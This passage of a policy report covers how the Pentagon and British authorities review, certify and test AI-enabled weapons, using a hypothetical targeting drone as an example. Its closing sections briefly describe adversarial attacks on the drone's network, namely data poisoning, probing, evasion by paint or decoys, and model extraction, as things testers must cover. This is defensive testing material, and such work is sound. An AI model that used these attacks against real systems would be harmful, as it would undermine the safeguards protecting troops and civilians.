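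The directive therefore does not clearly require anyone to understand how a model works internally. Reviewers could cite the rule on explainable technology to ask for interpretability evidence, but they could also approve a weapon without any.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version of the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and the department made administrative corrections in 2017. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the 2023 rewrite the first major policy update since 2012. But Horowitz, who also worked on the policy, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and said that the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every 10 years.

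The rewrite kept the basic procedure of the 2012 version, in which three senior officials review a weapon twice. It added the flowchart, the working group and the requirements for AI, including the rule on explainable technology. It also extended the exemptions to the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

Some smaller changes matter more for neural networks. The 2012 version said that testing and training "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, while the 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence" of this. The newer standard is more realistic for a neural network, because tests can only estimate how often it goes wrong, but officials must decide how much confidence is sufficient. The 2012 version also required regression testing after every change, which means repeating earlier tests to check that the software still passes them. The 2023 version calls for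 the "best-available" methods instead. Testers can still run regression tests, and they have good reason to when a network has been retrained.

The department also dropped a 2012 rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets by themselves if the link to the operator failed. Under the 2023 definitions, a drone designed to do this would count as autonomous, so it would need senior review unless it was exempt.

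### Waivers and Congress

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive's separate testing rules still apply, so a program with a waiver must produce test evidence, but the three senior officials do not have to examine it before troops receive the weapon.

The 2012 version did not allow the deputy secretary to waive the legal review on the reviewers' list. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but the 2023 version separately requires the military departments to conduct legal reviews, and the waiver clause does not cover that requirement. The 2012 version joined the three officials who could request a waiver with "and", which suggests they had to ask together, while the 2023 version lets any one of four officials ask. Neither version defines urgency or limits how long a waiver can last.

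Congress has since required the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon or technology, and the waiver's expected duration (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). The notice must be unclassified, although it can have a classified annex. The law also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the rewrite cannot remove the duty. But troops could be using a weapon for weeks before the committees learn that it skipped the senior review. Section 1061 also requires the department to cover legal reviews in its existing reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons.

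Several bills from June 2026 would go further. Senator Adam Schiff introduced one of them, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), on June 8. It would make senior review a legal requirement, so the department could not abolish it by rewriting a directive. The requirement would also cover semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or prioritize targets, so the example drone would need senior review unless one of the bill's exceptions applied.

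Schiff's bill would bring back the 2012 rule on lost communications and extend it to autonomous weapons. It would also require the technology to be explainable by relevant personnel "to the greatest extent possible". For a neural network, that extent depends on interpretability research, so the requirement could become stricter as methods improve. Like the directive, however, the bill sets no minimum for how well a weapon must be understood.

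The Senate Armed Services Committee based its text mainly on a different bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to Liang, the committee's draft of the 2027 defense authorization act would also write the existing review process into law. It would set criteria for verification and testing, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The draft relies on DOT&E to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang was unsure how the Senate draft would fare in the full Congress.

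### Is the directive too weak or too slow?

A growing number of governments and other organizations want international regulation of lethal autonomous weapons, or a ban (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the directive shows the department is serious about having policies for such weapons, but calls it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns these weapons raise.

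The waiver clause supports that criticism, because it lets one official set aside the senior review for a reason that the directive does not define. The lack of public information supports it too. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed senior review (DefenseScoop, 2023). There may have been no weapons of the relevant kind, or programs may have designed theirs to fit the exemptions. The public cannot easily find out which, because the department has said little about how it applies the directive (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

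Defenders of the directive see it as a way to manage these weapons, not ban them. Horowitz said in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". When the Department of Defense announced the new version, it presented its policy as transparent and said it was committed to using autonomous weapons responsibly and lawfully. The directive supports part of this defense, because it requires testing and a legal review even for exempt weapons. The claim of transparency is weaker. The department published its rules and has good reasons to keep details of individual weapons secret, but it could release the number of reviews, rejections and waivers without describing any weapon.

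*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions. One difficulty is that the directive defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement, yet allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets. The drone's network identifies targets, so the drone is semi-autonomous only because the operator makes the final choice. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring some targeting software under the directive even if it isn't built into a drone or missile.

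The existing definitions do not depend on any particular technology, so neural networks did not make them obsolete. But for the same reason, adding a neural network to a semi-autonomous weapon does not trigger senior review, however hard the network is to verify.

The White House complains that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary of defense to object to a hurried rewrite of the directive (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, after which allies might restrict American access to their bases. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the United States had fielded too quickly.

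Wood and Hamilton agree that reviews are too slow for weapons that use machine learning, but they doubt that cutting rules would fix this. A developer can finish the next version of a model before testing of the current one ends, and a fault found at the end of a review may affect every version built since. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, so that review runs alongside development. Companies could decide how much of the advice to take. The advisers might catch a fault early, but they could tell engineers what evidence to collect only if the military had already decided what evidence it would accept.

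## Setting requirements and deciding what evidence to demand

A military has to write down what a weapon must do before it can decide what evidence to accept about it. A commander may want a drone to "recognize enemy vehicles," but no test could show that it does, because the phrase gives no conditions or error rate. Safety authorities can then prescribe the checks a developer must carry out, as the main American standard does, or ask for an argument that the system is safe, as the British rules do.

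### Turning the drone's task into requirements

The word "enemy" has to come out of the requirement first, because both sides in a war may drive the same model of tank and only the drone's operator tells friend from foe. The term "armored fighting vehicle" also needs a definition. Some armies build ambulances on the same hull as their armored troop carriers, and the people who label the training images need a rule for these and for burned-out tanks.

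The drone's requirements already limit the wrong-target rate to 1 in 100. A network that nominated only the most obvious tank of the day would meet that limit and be useless, so the force also has to say what share of armored vehicles the network must find. Suppose it says 95 percent. Together with the envelope's limit of four other vehicles for every armored one, this fixes how often the network may mistake another vehicle for an armored one. Let *d* be the share of armored vehicles that the network nominates, *f* the share of other vehicles that it nominates, and *r* the number of other vehicles for each armored one. Then

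wrong-target rate = *rf* ÷ (*d* + *rf*)

Setting the rate to 0.01 and solving for *f* gives

*f* = *d* ÷ 99*r* = 0.95 ÷ 396 ≈ 0.0024

The network may therefore nominate at most about 1 in 420 of the other vehicles. This version is easier to check, because testers can show the network trucks and tanks separately without reproducing the battlefield mix. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, requirements should be testable in practice as well as in principle, which means that someone can put together a workable test program for them.

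A network that wrongly nominated eight of 4,000 other vehicles would pass even if those eight were the only ambulances in the area. Ambulances therefore need a stricter limit of their own.

A hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, can reveal such gaps. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, describes system-theoretic process analysis, a method that a US Army aviation and missile safety office is trying for AI. Analysts take each command in the system and ask what happens if it never comes, if it comes when it should not, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, and if it lasts too long or stops too soon. For the drone, the last question reveals a hazard that error rates do not measure. The network correctly nominates a tank, the tank drives behind a barn, and the box on the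 screen settles on a tractor coming out the other side. The analysts can find this hazard without knowing how the network works, but they do not learn how often it would happen.

Requirements for a learned component also have to cover its training data. In *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, Nagy (2022), a Navy engineer, gives advice on contracts. He found no official guidance on how much training data was enough or how good it had to be, and he calls this the "Achilles heel" of buying an AI system. He wants developers to deliver tables of the classes with little or no data, which for the drone would list the vehicle types with few or no images. He also wants them to justify using AI at all, since they should write ordinary code if they already know every input and the right output for it.

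Finally, the requirements must cover what the drone does outside the operating envelope. Its network divides its probabilities among the labels it has, so it will label a snow-covered tractor even if no training image contained snow. The force can require the drone to stop nominating when its altimeter reads more than 1,500 meters. The limit on other vehicles is harder to enforce, because the drone would have to count them with the same network whose errors the limit is meant to contain. A commander would have to estimate the mix of vehicles before launch.

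A fuller set of requirements might include these, with invented figures:

| Subject | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Trees cover less than 20 percent of the ground | Whether the error rates apply to a tank parked under one of the trees |
| Detection | The network nominates at least 95 percent of armored fighting vehicles in view | How much of a vehicle must show before it is "in view" |
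| Ambulances | The network nominates at most 1 in 10,000 | Which types, and with what markings |
| Training images | At least 500 of each listed vehicle in each listed kind of light and terrain | Vehicles that nobody listed |
| Leaving the envelope | The drone stops nominating within one second and alerts the operator | Conditions that no instrument on the drone measures |

None of these requirements specifies what an armored vehicle looks like. For conventional software, engineers break each high-level requirement into lower-level ones until a programmer can turn each into code. For a network, the training images take the place of that last step. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice to British military aviation, identifies low-level requirements and their verification as a particular difference between AI and traditional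 software. It asks developers to explain how hazard analysis, performance and data requirements, the training method and testing together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. The notice concerns systems that affect flight and airworthiness, so it does not clearly cover a targeting network, but such a network has the same gap in its requirements.

### Prescribing tasks by level of rigor

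The main US standard for preventing accidents with military equipment is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). It rates risks as safety engineers normally do, by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. But the standard states that engineers cannot estimate the failure probability of software from historical data the way they can for hardware. For software, it therefore combines severity with how much control the software has, giving a criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5. The index sets the level of rigor, which is the minimum analysis and testing the software must undergo.

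The standard defines software as instructions and data, so it covers a network's parameters. The drone's severity category is easy to settle because any accident that could kill someone is "catastrophic", the top category. The standard counts only unintentional deaths, so the crew of an enemy tank would not count, but people in an ambulance hit by mistake would. The 2012 text did not single out civilians. A September 2023 change added a definition of civilian harm and told programs to identify requirements for reducing it, according to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*.

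For software that could contribute to a death, the remaining steps look like this:

| Control category | What it means | Index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Nobody and nothing can step in safely to prevent the accident | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | An independent safeguard or an operator has time to step in | 1 | Same as above |
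| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Someone must complete the command, and redundant, independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | Same, without the code |
| 4. Influential | The software informs an operator, who does not have to act to avoid an accident | 3 | Same, without the design or the code |
| 5. No safety impact | The software controls nothing hazardous and provides no safety information | 5 | None |

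Index 4, which requires only safety testing, applies to less severe accidents.

Choosing the drone's control category is harder. A contractor could argue for category 4 because the drone fires only if the operator approves, so the operator can avoid an accident by doing nothing. But that category covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard elsewhere reserves for minor harm. Category 3 fits the operator's role in completing the command, but it requires redundant, independent safeguards, and the drone has one operator watching video from the same camera that feeds the network. That leaves category 2, though its wording does not fit exactly either. Categories 4, 3 and 2 give indexes of 3, 2 and 1 respectively, and only index 1, the strictest, requires code analysis.

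The operator's approval exempts the drone from senior review under Directive 3000.09, but it doesn't change the software criticality index under MIL-STD-882E unless other safeguards support it.

The drone's network also fits poorly with the standard's premise about probability, because testers can estimate how often it picks the wrong vehicle within its envelope, as they might estimate how often a fuse fails. A safety engineer could therefore also use the ordinary risk table. If the operator catches nine out of ten wrong nominations, about 1 strike in 991 hits the wrong kind of vehicle. The standard's example scale calls that rate "occasional", which covers probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and an occasional catastrophic accident is a High risk. A slightly better operator would lower the risk to Serious, but reaching Medium would require a rate below one in a million. These ratings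 depend on counting per strike, and the standard also allows programs to count per flight hour or over the life of one drone.

The responsible authority can accept a High risk once a representative of the users has formally agreed, so the rating does not ban a weapon. But the standard advises programs not to rely on procedures and training alone against catastrophic hazards, so telling operators to look carefully would be a poor safeguard.

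### What the tasks yield for a network

For index 1, the program must do all four kinds of analysis as well as the tests. The standard's appendix suggests specific tasks, such as tracing each safety function to the code that implements it, walking through that code line by line, and having independent reviewers check it.

| Task | Software that controls firing | The drone's network |
|---|---|---|
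| Requirements analysis | Finds missing or conflicting rules | Finds missing limits, such as one for ambulances |
| Tracing | Links each requirement to particular lines of code | Links every recognition requirement to the same file of parameters |
| Architecture analysis | Shows which parts can send the firing command | Shows that a nomination cannot cause firing without approval |
| Design analysis | Checks the logic before anyone writes code | Checks the network's layout, labeling rules and error measure, but not what it learned |
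| Code analysis | Finds faulty instructions | Checks the short program that runs the network; the parameters stay unexplained |
| Safety testing | Confirms what the analysis predicts | Supplies nearly all the evidence about recognition |

Several of these tasks remain worth doing. A design review might reveal that training penalized confusing an ambulance with a tank no more than confusing a tank with a truck. A code review might reveal that the drone's software swaps red and blue in the camera image before passing it to the network. Architecture analysis may be the most useful, because it examines how the rest of the drone responds when the network gives a wrong answer, and reviewers can understand those other parts.

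Tracing and code analysis lose most of their value when applied to a neural network. Engineers normally trace requirements to code to find requirements that no code implements and code that no requirement calls for, but they can't find either in a network's parameters. They could trace requirements to training images instead. This would reveal a lack of ambulance images, for example, but having enough of them would not show that the network had learned to recognize ambulances.

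The standard requires programs to perform the analysis but does not say how much it must reveal. A program could review the code that runs the network, list the parameters as data and report the task complete. A stricter safety engineer would call the task incomplete. In that case, the standard requires the program to record the software's contribution to risk as High, and the program manager decides whether to fund the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. But no amount of funding would complete the analysis of the parameters in full, so the program could only seek acceptance or change the design.

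### Revising the standard for AI

The Air Force drafted MIL-STD-882F, a successor to MIL-STD-882E, in January 2021. According to *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), the draft's cover letter said that the existing standard assumed deterministic software and was "woefully lacking" on AI. The draft included a separate but unfinished criticality index for AI.

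The department then set up a joint working group to decide whether to revise the standard or adopt one from outside government. According to Hales, the group identified 31 possible replacements, judged one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it in December 2022. By October 2024, a technical team had found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, said the Air Force would prepare 882F in increments if the group recommended a revision and the department's standards council approved it.

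No successor to 882E appears to have come into use. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited it in a safety supplement dated May 1, and GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *Standard Practice System Safety*, lists the 2023 version as the latest. Meanwhile, the Ground Based Operational Surveillance System, a military camera system Green gives as an example, uses machine learning to detect people and vehicles in video.

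Individual offices have written their own guidance. Nagy, with Navy funding, developed level-of-rigor tasks for AI by building a mock system of two delivery robots and a route planner. Green counts fourteen tasks, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. How many apply depends on how much confidence the program needs. The tasks consist largely of questions for developers, such as whether an outside reviewer will check the training data. Mutuel writes that current Army safety requirements are "likely not adapted" to AI, and that the office has begun to rewrite its software safety regulation. The rewrite covers how to assign a control category, which tasks each level of rigor needs and how to judge anomalies.

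These efforts shift scrutiny from the parameters to the data and process that produced them, which is sensible because people can inspect both. But a careful process can still produce a network that treats mud as a sign of armor, and the fourteen tasks would reveal this only if someone thought to look for it in the data or test for it.

### Demanding an argument

Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 sets safety goals and largely leaves contractors to choose how to meet them. Their evidence has to support a safety case that is, in the standard's words, "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The UK Ministry of Defence (2026) ties safety case reports, where they apply, to the approval points in a system's life.

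A safety case connects evidence to a claim. Suppose the claim is that the drone's network will pick the wrong vehicle in less than 1 percent of its nominations in service, and the evidence is a 0.8 percent error rate on a set of test images. The safety case must give reasons for believing that the images resemble what the drone will see in service, and a reviewer can challenge those reasons. Under MIL-STD-882E, the same test would complete a task even if nobody had written down why its result supports the claim.

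The Military Aviation Authority has kept this approach for AI and says that 00-56 and its other existing frameworks still apply to uncrewed aircraft. It wants performance targets that fit the operating context and evidence whose strength matches the risk. It warns that testing in all foreseeable conditions is infeasible and does not replace sound development. But it says it cannot prescribe a solution to the problem of low-level requirements unless the rest of the aircraft limits what the AI can do. For certified aircraft, each applicant must therefore agree on an approach with the authority.

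The British Ministry of Defence sets out its general rules on AI in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), and calls the first part the principal framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. According to the summary in AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, all military AI must follow five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The publication also gives guidance on ethics governance, safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life. The second part is a toolkit for assessing ethical risk. *Supporting Resources*, a page for a military AI ethics tool, says the toolkit is not currently available to the public, so outsiders cannot see the questions that officials use to apply the principles.

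### The York method

The University of York's AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for writing the part of a safety case that deals with a learned component. The Military Aviation Authority lists it among the guidance that applicants can use. AMLAS has six stages, and each produces evidence and a piece of the argument. For the drone they would run as follows:

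1. **Scope.** The team describes what the network does, where it will work and which hazards of the whole drone it could contribute to.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns those hazards into limits on the network, such as nominating at most 1 in 420 other vehicles, and states the haze and lighting in which the limits must hold.
3. **Data.** The team specifies relevant, complete, accurate and balanced images, and sets some aside that the people training the network will not see.
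4. **Training.** The developers record and justify their choice of network and settings, and test it as they go.
5. **Verification.** People who did not train the network test it on the images set aside and compare the results with each requirement.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network on the drone, test it with the real camera and plan how to handle errors in service.

AMLAS gives the training data a formal place in the argument, which neither Defence Standard 00-56 nor MIL-STD-882E was written to do. However, it does not set the limits, and it starts from safety requirements already written for the whole system. If the drone's engineers left ambulances out of those requirements, the network's team could complete all six stages without noticing the omission.

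### A short safety case for the drone

The top claim might be that, within its operating envelope, the drone's risk of striking anything other than an armored fighting vehicle is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Five smaller claims would support it.

- **The requirements cover the hazards.** The evidence is the hazard analysis. Its weakness is anything the analysts did not imagine.
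- **The images represent the envelope.** The evidence is a count of images for each vehicle type, height, kind of light and terrain. A count cannot show whether the images share some accidental feature, such as mud under every tank.
- **The network meets its limits.** The evidence is its score on images set aside and in flight trials. This claim depends on the previous one, because a score on unrepresentative images means little.
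- **The drone stops nominating outside its envelope.** Tests of the altimeter and light sensor support this for height and daylight, but not for the mix of vehicles.
- **The operator rejects most wrong nominations.** The evidence is a trial in which testers insert wrong nominations without telling the operators. Tired operators in combat may do worse.

Someone still has to argue that the remaining risk is tolerable. Where AI replaces or assists an existing method, the Military Aviation Authority suggests showing that it is "Globally At Least Equivalent" to that method. If crews without the network attacked the wrong kind of vehicle in 1 strike out of 200, a drone that did so in 1 out of 991 would look much better. But "globally" implies a comparison of overall performance, so the drone could pass and still hit more ambulances than the crews did, unless the case included a separate requirement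 for ambulances.

Writing the case this way shows a reviewer which claims to question. A reviewer at the ministry could ask for more images without mud, or for interpretability evidence about whether the network relies on the mud. The developer could instead state the same five claims confidently, attach several hundred pages, and hope that no reviewer questions them.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

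On September 2, 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The design had contained this hazard for decades, and the aircraft had a recently completed safety case meant to find such hazards.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key risks. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, and the inquiry found that it had not made this clear to its customer. Neither the ministry's project team nor its independent adviser, QinetiQ, checked the work properly. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more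 than 30 years. People used the safety case to document what they already believed. He thought a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases, written largely in-house by the ministry with the involvement of the people who operate the aircraft. He wanted to call them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of trying to prove safety. The name did not catch on, but the ministry adopted other reforms. In April 2010 it created the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the people who buy and fly aircraft. The ministry also made named senior officers, known as duty holders, personally accountable for risks to life. In its 2025 notice on AI, the authority tells aircraft operators to keep monitoring for "counter-evidence of system Safety", which reflects some of Haddon-Cave's thinking.

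The drone's safety case could fail in the same way if people assumed the drone was safe because of a high test score, as they assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An engineer who suspected the Nimrod's duct could inspect it, but a reviewer who suspects that the network relies on mud has to design an experiment, and a duty holder may not know which experiment to ask for.

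### A claims-based proposal for the Pentagon

In 2025, staff of the Pentagon's AI office and two research organizations proposed a similar approach for the United States. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025) would have each program defend a single top-level claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The structured argument for this claim is called an "assurance case". It is broader than the drone's safety case because it also covers effectiveness, so a network that missed half the tanks would fail even if it never nominated an ambulance as a target.

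The proposal is partly a response to how the Pentagon divides its reviews. Cybersecurity testers might look for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical reliability. Both might miss that an enemy could fool the robot's vision with a printed patch. A single case would bring their evidence together, and developers would not have to repeat tests for each office.

The process has three phases. Developers first define the claims, the evidence each one needs and the people who will accept it, and record these in an assurance plan. They then test the system, fix problems and build the case until those people accept the case. After fielding, the approval lasts only while the system is used within the approved scope, remains effective and has acceptable risks. The plan specifies who monitors these conditions and what triggers a new assessment, and it would normally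 cover retraining. MIL-STD-882E also requires programs to manage risk after fielding, but it has no specific provisions for retrained models.

Kapusta and colleagues intend the process to use the results of existing reviews, not replace those reviews, so the level-of-rigor tasks could supply evidence for the case. MIL-STD-882E does not specify what a completed code analysis proves about the network, so a reviewer would have to ask.

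The framework also leaves each program to set an acceptable error rate, choose test methods and assign roles. Developers establish the criteria that others will use to express their confidence, though they are supposed to seek guidance from their organization. After the Nimrod crash, British reformers wanted to stop leaving safety cases to contractors. A Pentagon program that let its contractor write both the criteria and the case would take the risk those reformers had tried to remove. Developers are also supposed to keep going until the case is accepted, and the process includes no step for abandoning a system. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programs will need more detail on each step, and a clearer fit with existing policy, before they can use the framework.

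## Testing the model and the complete system

Most of the evidence about what the drone's network recognizes has to come from tests, and three Pentagon documents describe how to run them. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules that operational testers must follow for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labeled examples, as the drone's developers did. It does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, guided by rewards.

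The other two documents, both from the Department of Defense, only give advice, mainly to developmental testers. One is the AI guidebook of February 2025. The other is the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), which covers systems that act physically on their own, such as a drone that flies itself, but not decision aids that only advise people.

Testers evaluate the images first, then the network, and then the drone with the network installed. If developers retrain the network, testers have to start again from the images, so the AI guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development.

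### Checking the data

A network can learn errors from its training images. The AI guidebook has testers verify that the data are correct and validate that they suit the mission. Ten thousand correctly labeled pictures of tanks in a desert would pass verification but fail validation for a drone that will fly over farmland.

Developers can help by supplying a data card, a short document that records where the images came from, why they were collected, how the developers altered them and what limitations they have. The balance of the images also matters. The guidebook uses "giraffing" for a model that reports giraffes where there are none because its training set had too many pictures with giraffes and too few without. Similarly, if nearly every training image showed an armored vehicle, the drone's network might report armored vehicles in images that contain none.

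The tester has to decide how much of the developers' work to take on trust. Nobody can recheck a million image labels by hand, and a random sample usually misses rare mistakes. If an enemy has slipped 50 doctored images into the million, a check of 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of including at least one. The department requires programs to verify and validate such data and to have an authority accept the data for a stated use, but when the AI guidebook came out, it had issued no official guidance on how to do this.

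### Testing the network alone

The manual divides the data into four sets. "Validation" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of weapons testing.

| Set | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Sets the network's parameters | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Helps developers choose settings during training | Developers and testers |
| Test | Measures the trained network | Developers and testers |
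| Independent test | Measures it again, partly in unfamiliar conditions | Testers only |

Test images can resemble the training images too closely. Suppose the developers film vehicles from the air, cut the video into frames and randomly set aside 20 percent of the frames for testing, which is within the 10 to 30 percent that the AI guidebook describes as typical. Each of a test frame's two neighbors then has an 80 percent chance of being in the training set, so 96 percent of test frames (1 − 0.2²) have at least one nearly identical neighbor there. The network could score well by recognizing particular tanks in particular fields.

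Testers could avoid this by setting aside whole flights, over other ground and with other vehicles, for the test set. The manual does not clearly require that. The independent test set must have "no common instance" with the other sets, but two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are different instances, so one could be used for training and the other for testing. However, the manual also calls for unfamiliar examples and suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data. A tester who did both would probably notice the problem.

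A test set can also be too different. Night images would produce failures that matter little for a drone limited to daylight. It makes sense to take most of the images from within the operating envelope and some from just outside it, to show what happens when the drone leaves the envelope.

Test images also lose value with repeated use. Suppose developers train 20 versions of the network, all with a true wrong-target rate of 1 in 100, and score each version on 1,000 nominations. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best one has about a 3 in 4 chance of getting five or fewer wrong, which would make it look at least twice as good as it is. The independent set guards against this because the developers never see it. But if testers report its scores after every round of training, developers can start choosing versions by those scores too. The manual says the independent set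 should grow over time, and adding fresh images would help with this problem.

The tester also has to choose what to measure. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be badly misleading. Over the highway with 1,000 armored vehicles and 100,000 others, a network that never nominated anything would be 99 percent accurate. Precision and recall are more useful. Precision is the share of nominations that are right, and the drone's wrong-target limit means that it must be at least 99 percent. Recall is the share of armored vehicles that the network nominates, which must be at least 95 percent. Developers often combine the two into an F1 score:

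F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A network with 99 percent precision and 95 percent recall has an F1 score of 0.97. Swapping the two percentages leaves the score unchanged but raises the rate of wrong targets to five times the limit. According to the AI guidebook, testers should check that the measure developers train for matches what troops need. Its example is a chemical alarm whose contractor earns rewards for detecting attacks. The contractor then penalizes missed attacks so heavily in training that the alarm may go off too often to be usable.

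Average performance is a poor guide to the worst case, and tests spread evenly across the conditions of use can miss it. The manual mentions combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of conditions systematically. If height, light, ground and camouflage have three values each, there are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. Those nine tests cover only 9 of the 27 combinations of height, light and camouflage, so they would probably miss the problem if the network failed only on netted trucks seen from 500 meters in evening light.

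Such failures can occur anywhere in a network's operating envelope, not only at the edges. The AI guidebook therefore suggests automated searches in which each result determines the next test. A tester might start with a truck that the network correctly ignores, vary the sun, the height and the tarpaulin, and keep whichever change most raises the probability the network assigns to "armored vehicle". A search like this can find a failure that thousands of random tests would miss, but it can't show how often troops would encounter it. Testers can estimate that from random samples of realistic conditions, though they need very many samples if the failure is rare.

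Metamorphic testing doesn't require correct labels. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. Mirroring a frame should not change the label, and shifting the frame ten pixels to the left should move the bounding box ten pixels to the left. The method detects only inconsistency, so a network that mistakes an ambulance for a tank in both the original and the mirrored frame would pass.

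### Installing the network in the drone

The network on the drone may differ slightly from the one that developers tested on a large computer. Engineers may have to compress it to fit the drone's small processor, for example by storing each parameter with fewer digits. Most outputs would stay the same, but a truck that had scored just below the threshold for nomination could now score just above it. The manual requires testers to consider such effects, and its operational tests focus on the model as part of the whole system.

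Testers must decide how much to test the parts separately. A test of the whole drone can reveal problems that a test of the network alone would miss, such as a vibrating camera that blurs the picture. But it also makes the cause of a failure harder to trace. When the box on the screen jumps from a tank to a tractor, the fault could lie in the camera, the network or the software that follows a vehicle from frame to frame.

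Recording the camera's frames and the network's outputs during each flight would let engineers replay the frames through the network alone. The drone's designers have to leave room for the recording equipment. Developers often remove such equipment before fielding a system, but the AI guidebook suggests that keeping it may be worth the extra weight and power, since retraining can change a model's performance unpredictably.

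### Simulated tests

Testers can't fly the drone over every combination of vehicles, weather and terrain, but a simulator can run thousands of cases, including ones too dangerous or expensive to stage. The AI guidebook quotes Defense Science Board advice to simulate most cases, then check in the real world that the drone behaves the same way in the extreme ones. Testers can also combine the two methods, for example by flying a real drone over an empty field while feeding its network pictures of simulated tanks.

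The main choice in simulation is between speed and realism. A quick simulation might skip the images and assume that the network finds 95 percent of tanks. It could help a commander plan missions, but testers couldn't learn anything about the network from it. The most realistic simulations run the drone's actual software in real time on simulated camera images. The government then needs the rights to that software and people who can keep it working in the simulator as the software changes.

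Simulated images can leave out important details. If simulated tanks raise no dust, the tests cannot show whether dust hides them from the network. Simulated images may also contain clues that real ones lack, such as unnaturally sharp edges around tanks. A network trained and tested in the same simulator could learn to rely on those edges and get an excellent score.

The AI guidebook suggests comparing real and synthetic images with principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways a set of images varies. Very different results would suggest a flaw in the synthetic images. Similar results would be weaker evidence that the synthetic images are sound, because the network might rely on a detail that contributes little to the overall variation. Testers can also check during training whether the network improves on synthetic images but not on real ones.

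Before trusting a simulator, testers need to compare it with live results. According to the guidebook, methods for doing this with few live tests do not work for conditions that have no live data and where behavior may be highly nonlinear, meaning small changes can have large effects. Neural networks often behave that way. The simulator is therefore hardest to check where it would be most useful, such as in a battle with dozens of decoys that would be too expensive to stage.

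### Enemy countermeasures

Tests can include an enemy and still miss the countermeasures that a real enemy will use. The manual requires live fire tests, which examine how well a system survives attack and destroys its targets, to include several kinds of attack on AI:

- data poisoning, which corrupts the data that developers or testers use;
- interrogation, which means sending a model inputs to learn how it responds;
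- evasion, which for the drone could mean paint, netting or decoys;
- extraction, which in computer security usually means copying a model or its data by studying its outputs.

The manual's glossary, however, defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data. That is an ordinary use of the technology, not an attack, so testers may not know what to test.

Testers also have to decide whether to use countermeasures that intelligence officers have observed or to invent new ones. The developers have probably trained the network on the known ones, so the drone is likely to pass a test that uses them. If it fails against an invented one, such as a new way of painting trucks, the contractor can object that no enemy would do that.

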